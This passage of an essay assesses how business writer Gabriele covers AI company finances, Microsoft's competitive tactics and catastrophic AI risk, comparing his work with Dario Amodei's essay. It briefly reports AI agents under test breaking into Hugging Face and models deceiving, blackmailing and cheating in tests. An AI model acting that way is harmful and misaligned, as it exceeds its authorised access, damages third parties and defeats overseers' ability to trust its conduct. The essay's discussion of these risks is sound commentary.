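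Casado was right about revenue. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) put the company's sales for the quarter at $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. At that pace, its first-day value was about 26 times its annual revenue, compared with about 46 times for AOL at its peak. Anthropic is also growing faster than AOL was.

But Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the quarter, after a profit in the one before, and blamed mainly expensive short-term contracts for computing power. Its quarterly growth slowed from about 144 per cent to about 47 per cent. It has also committed to about $895 billion of future spending, roughly thirteen years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. If sales kept growing by 47 per cent a quarter, Anthropic would take in about $195 billion over the next four quarters and the commitments would look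 manageable, but they would be ruinous if growth stopped. Casado was reassured that rich companies were paying for the infrastructure, but much of the obligation now belongs to a company that is not yet reliably profitable, so the contrast with WorldCom is weaker than when he drew it.

OpenAI looks more exposed. Its annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, almost unchanged in two months, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Fortune cited, although OpenAI says it is growing rapidly. The Next Web reported third-quarter revenue of $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. Two months is too short to establish a trend, and the quarter's revenue was almost three times that of a year earlier. But OpenAI was one of Casado's two examples of a company with real revenue, and its loss that quarter was larger than its revenue.

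The other example was Cursor, which SpaceX has since bought. The sale may have been a good result for a16z, but the price SpaceX paid doesn't show how much the product will earn. Gabriele's worry about the cheques of 2019 is also unresolved. If he was right in October 2025 that the market had 18 months or two years left, it would turn between April and October 2027.

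## How seriously does he take concentrated power and catastrophic risk?

Gabriele writes about the power of large technology companies mainly as a question of strategy. He notices when their methods are harsh, but judges the methods by whether they work. His own views on catastrophic risk are harder to find. The free parts of his recent essays don't discuss it, though he has interviewed guests who do.

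### The Nadella playbook

Microsoft's investment in OpenAI gave one of the world's largest companies a stake in a leading frontier lab. *The Satya Nadella Playbook* (Gabriele, 2026), published on 26 March, profiles the chief executive who made that investment. Nadella took over in 2014 from Steve Ballmer, under whom revenue had nearly quadrupled while the share price sat at about $30. The company reached a value of $3 trillion during Nadella's tenure. Gabriele spent three months on the piece, reading shareholder letters and internal emails from court filings and interviewing former executives in confidence.

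Gabriele turned what he learned into seven rules phrased in the language of royal courts and war, such as "Remake the aristocracy beneath you" and "Hone your sharpest knife". The subtitle refers to Nadella's "ruthless realpolitik". Gabriele also mocks the "cheery banalities" in Nadella's memoir and asks whether there is more to him than his gentle public manner. This criticism keeps the piece from being mere publicity, but its purpose is to advise people who want to build companies, much as Machiavelli advised princes.

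The clearest example is a change to Microsoft's licences, which Gabriele says "imposed a 400% tax on competitors' cloud customers". Microsoft sells Windows Server, which many businesses depend on, and also rents out computing power through its cloud service, Azure, so it can charge more for the software when a customer runs it on a rival's cloud. Taken literally, a 400 per cent tax would raise the price of a $100 licence to $500, and the rival would have to absorb the difference or lose the customer. Google complained to the European Commission about a mark-up of this size in 2024, and the British competition regulator concluded in 2025 that Microsoft's licensing was harming competition between cloud providers.

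Gabriele's word "tax" suggests he understands who pays. But he presents the manoeuvre as something a reader might want to learn. He includes the licences in a list of reasons to subscribe, just before the OpenAI investment, and the free part of the essay contains nothing about regulators or what the customers lost.

Gabriele traces Microsoft's investment in OpenAI to "a panicked 2019 email". This is probably the email in which Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Nadella and Bill Gates that he was very worried about Google's lead in AI. Microsoft put $1 billion into OpenAI the following month. Gabriele puts the eventual total at $13 billion, which matches the "$13 billion-plus" that Brady and Gordon (2024) report in *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella is facing the AI arms race with urgency*.

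The last of the seven rules, "If you can't win the future, at least don't lose it", fits this investment well, although Gabriele explains the rule only to subscribers. A company that can't build the best AI itself can buy part of one that might. Brady and Gordon thought the partnership had given Microsoft "a clear lead". Two years later, Gabriele made a more modest claim that is closer to the rule, writing only that Nadella had positioned the company "to keep pace".

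The investment had mixed effects for the public. It let Microsoft, an old giant, share in the success of a new industry. But it also paid for computing power that OpenAI needed to compete with Google, which might otherwise have dominated the field. The licence surcharge has no comparable benefit, because it makes rivals' clouds more expensive without improving Microsoft's.

This difference bears on Gabriele's reason for studying such methods. He concedes that they are "often uncomfortable", but writes that understanding them is essential "if you believe progress depends on innovation, as we do". The belief is reasonable, and it explains why he spends so much time on founders and chief executives. But companies can gain power without inventing anything, and can use it to hold back others that would. Gabriele promises to set out the "benefits and tradeoffs" of each rule, so he may deal with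 this in the paid part, though he could instead mean tradeoffs for the manager.

### Google and ChatGPT

Gabriele had already written about the other side of this contest in *All the Answers* (Gabriele, 2023), subtitled "How much should Google worry about ChatGPT?" It came out on 10 February 2023, three days after Microsoft announced that it was putting OpenAI's technology into its search engine, Bing. Only subscribers can read his answer, and the public part of the essay doesn't show whether he expected Google to lose its hold on search.

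In December 2022, Fortune (2022) raised the same question, noting that Google's parent company had earned $149 billion in a year from search and its other web properties, and quoting a TechCrunch editor who thought ChatGPT "should have Google scared". Google has since become one of the leading developers of AI, so an investor who wrote the company off because of the threat would have been wrong.

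The subtitle presents the matter as Google's problem. Someone worried about concentrated power would instead start by asking whether the public would be better off with several sources of answers, or whether one dominant company would replace another. Gabriele may have raised that question later in the essay.

### An unsigned essay on regulation

In September 2023 The Generalist published "Life in a Kingdom of Dangerous Magic", subtitled "Or, why regulating artificial intelligence is so difficult". There is no proof that Gabriele wrote it, though it would otherwise be the obvious source for his views on AI law. The Generalist's archive page lists no author for it, though it does for most other posts about AI.

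The missing name doesn't mean that a guest wrote the essay either. The July 2023 edition of "What to Watch in AI" also lists no author, while the November 2022 and March 2023 editions carry Gabriele's name. The omission could be a fault in the site. Without better evidence, the essay shows only that his publication took the subject seriously enough to run a piece on it.

The piece's title and subtitle present AI as powerful, dangerous and hard for governments to control. That view is compatible with almost any policy. Someone who thinks regulation is difficult may want governments to leave AI alone, or to start early because the work will take so long.

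### What he asks his guests

Gabriele published four essays and seven podcast episodes between 5 February and 14 April 2026. The essays were about running a fund, joining Hummingbird, Satya Nadella, and a former spy's book on getting people to talk. The free parts of these essays don't discuss alignment, extinction, regulation or a pause in AI development. Four of the seven podcast guests were building AI, but none of their episodes has a chapter title about safety or regulation.

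One of those episodes, "Why One Superintelligence Is More Dangerous Than a Thousand", is nevertheless about danger. It came out two days before the Nadella playbook. The guest, Vincent Weisser, runs Prime Intellect, a startup that builds open tools for training AI models. According to the episode notes, he worries less about misaligned AI than about AI perfectly aligned with the interests of a few institutions. He sees "locking in a very narrow monoculture" as the biggest risk, and many superintelligences in many hands as the remedy.

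Weisser is right that solving alignment wouldn't settle who controls AI. An AI that faithfully serves one company or government could make its owner very hard to remove from power. But spreading the technology creates other risks. A developer who releases a model openly can't recall it if terrorists start using it. A thousand misaligned systems also aren't necessarily safer than one, because developers who train on similar data with similar methods may produce models with the same faults. Weisser also has a commercial interest in his answer, because his company's business is open AI.

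About eight minutes of the conversation were about why open models matter. The notes don't include Gabriele's questions, so it's unclear whether he raised any of these objections. He is capable of doing so, since he pressed Casado on valuations.

Another guest, Eve Bodnia, touched on human control. Her company, Logical Intelligence, makes what she calls energy-based reasoning models. Such a model gives low scores to answers that fit the rules, then looks for the answer with the lowest score. Bodnia argues that people must keep setting those rules. This could work well for a power grid, where engineers know most of the rules, but it helps less with alignment in general because nobody can write down everything people care about.

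Gabriele has also interviewed the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord about extinction, in an episode called "Existential Risk and the Future of Humanity". Its subtitle lists AI first among the threats, before pandemics and nuclear weapons. In his book *The Precipice*, Ord estimated a one in six chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years, with misaligned AI the largest single source at one in ten. The book and the interview also appear in the notes to Gabriele's February 2026 conversation with Markus Villig, founder of the ride-hailing company Bolt, so the subject seems to have come up there too.

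Gabriele may not accept Ord's numbers, but he evidently doesn't think the subject is beneath discussion.

All of this came before the best-known AI incident of 2026, so nothing Gabriele published in the spring can show what he thought of it. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. METR found that about 700 agents had joined the attack. Gabriele's introduction to the Park interview in November was good-humoured, but it was about simulated people, and its tone is not evidence of how he judged the year's events.

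His silence is weak evidence that he is unconcerned, even apart from the paywall. He talks for hours on the podcast and could have mentioned alignment in any conversation without it getting its own chapter. Writers also leave out things they consider important when they have nothing new to add. But nothing here shows that he is privately alarmed.

### The case made by the head of a frontier lab

In January 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay of about 20,000 words on what could go wrong with AI. Comparing Gabriele's work with it is one way to judge how much of the subject he has covered. Amodei asks readers to imagine a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", made up of millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works by itself for days or weeks, and thinks 10 to 100 times as fast as a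 person. He thought this could be one or two years away, though it might take considerably longer.

Amodei has five worries about such a country. It might have hostile aims of its own. Terrorists might use it to cause destruction, and a dictator or rogue company might use it to seize power. Even if it were peaceful, it might put huge numbers of people out of work and concentrate wealth. And the speed of change might destabilise societies in ways nobody has foreseen.

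He thinks AI could turn on people even though its makers train it to obey. Developers have already seen models deceive, blackmail and cheat in tests, and he compares training a model to growing something rather than building it. But he also rejects the view that AI will inevitably seek power. That view depends on a model single-mindedly pursuing one goal, whereas Anthropic's researchers find that models pick up a wide range of humanlike motives from the text they learn from.

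Amodei makes the more modest claim that models develop strange behaviour for many reasons, and that some of it will be persistent and some destructive. For example, a model that has read many stories about AI rebelling against humanity might come to expect the same of itself. The damage models could do grows as they become more capable. He doesn't think first principles show that catastrophe is probable, and he considers humanity's odds good if it acts carefully. For now he wants limited rules, with stronger ones if the evidence of danger grows.

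Quartz criticized Amodei's essay as coming from "a podium built out of venture capital", and took its thesis to be that nobody in the race can be trusted to slow down. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger thezvi objected to Amodei's complaint that some earlier warnings had sounded like religion or science fiction. He thought that people who dismiss a logical argument because of how it sounds are just matching patterns. He blamed much of the backlash against such warnings on Marc Andreessen, who also backs Gabriele's fund. Gabriele has not adopted Andreessen's position in any of the statements covered here.

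Gabriele's own work deals mainly with the fourth and fifth of Amodei's worries. He wrote in 2022 that AI would probably take over the jobs of writers and painters, and he has written about synthetic friends and the loss of a shared culture. His interview with Weisser covers the seizure of power, and his interview with Ord covers hostile AI. The largest gap in his coverage is the danger of terrorists using AI, although Ord may have discussed it.

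The two men are closer in what they expect AI to be able to do. Amodei's definition of powerful AI includes proving unsolved theorems and writing "extremely good novels", and Gabriele has forecast both great machine-written fiction and AI that surpasses human intelligence. So he already accepts much of the premise that worries Amodei, and he responds mostly with sadness about human obsolescence. But the pet dog in his burden of knowledge essay is comfortable only because its owner wishes it well, and nothing guarantees that AI, or the people who control it, would treat us well.

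### Is this a business writer's job?

The best defence of Gabriele is that nobody has to write about everything. His readers pay for research on companies and investors, which he knows well. Amodei himself complains that some of the least sensible voices rose to the top of the debate in 2023 and 2024, and that people who don't work with AI every day are badly miscalibrated about how it will behave. A writer who accepts this might reasonably leave the subject to specialists. Gabriele did interview one of them, Ord, for an audience of founders and investors who might not otherwise have heard him.

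The main objection is that danger affects what a company is worth, so a business writer can't leave it out. Suppose an AI company would be worth $100 billion if nothing went wrong, but has a one-in-ten chance of an accident that leads to lawsuits and strict new rules and halves its value. An investor should pay no more than $95 billion. The possibility is real, since California sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face attack, according to the Los Angeles Times.

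This objection works well for accidents that a company would survive, but badly for the worst cases. If AI killed everyone, an investor's other holdings would be worthless too, so the possibility gives him no financial reason to prefer a different share. Limited liability has a similar effect on a smaller scale, because shareholders can't lose more than they put in, however much the company harms other people. A competent analysis of an AI company's value could therefore leave out most of what worries Amodei and Ord, so the reason to write about catastrophic risk has to be that it matters to the public.

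The defence covers Gabriele's Nadella playbook, which is meant only to explain how a manager rebuilt a company. It is less convincing for his essays on the future of stories and of human knowledge, where he went beyond business and asked what will become of people once AI surpasses them. That question includes whether the AI will do what people want.
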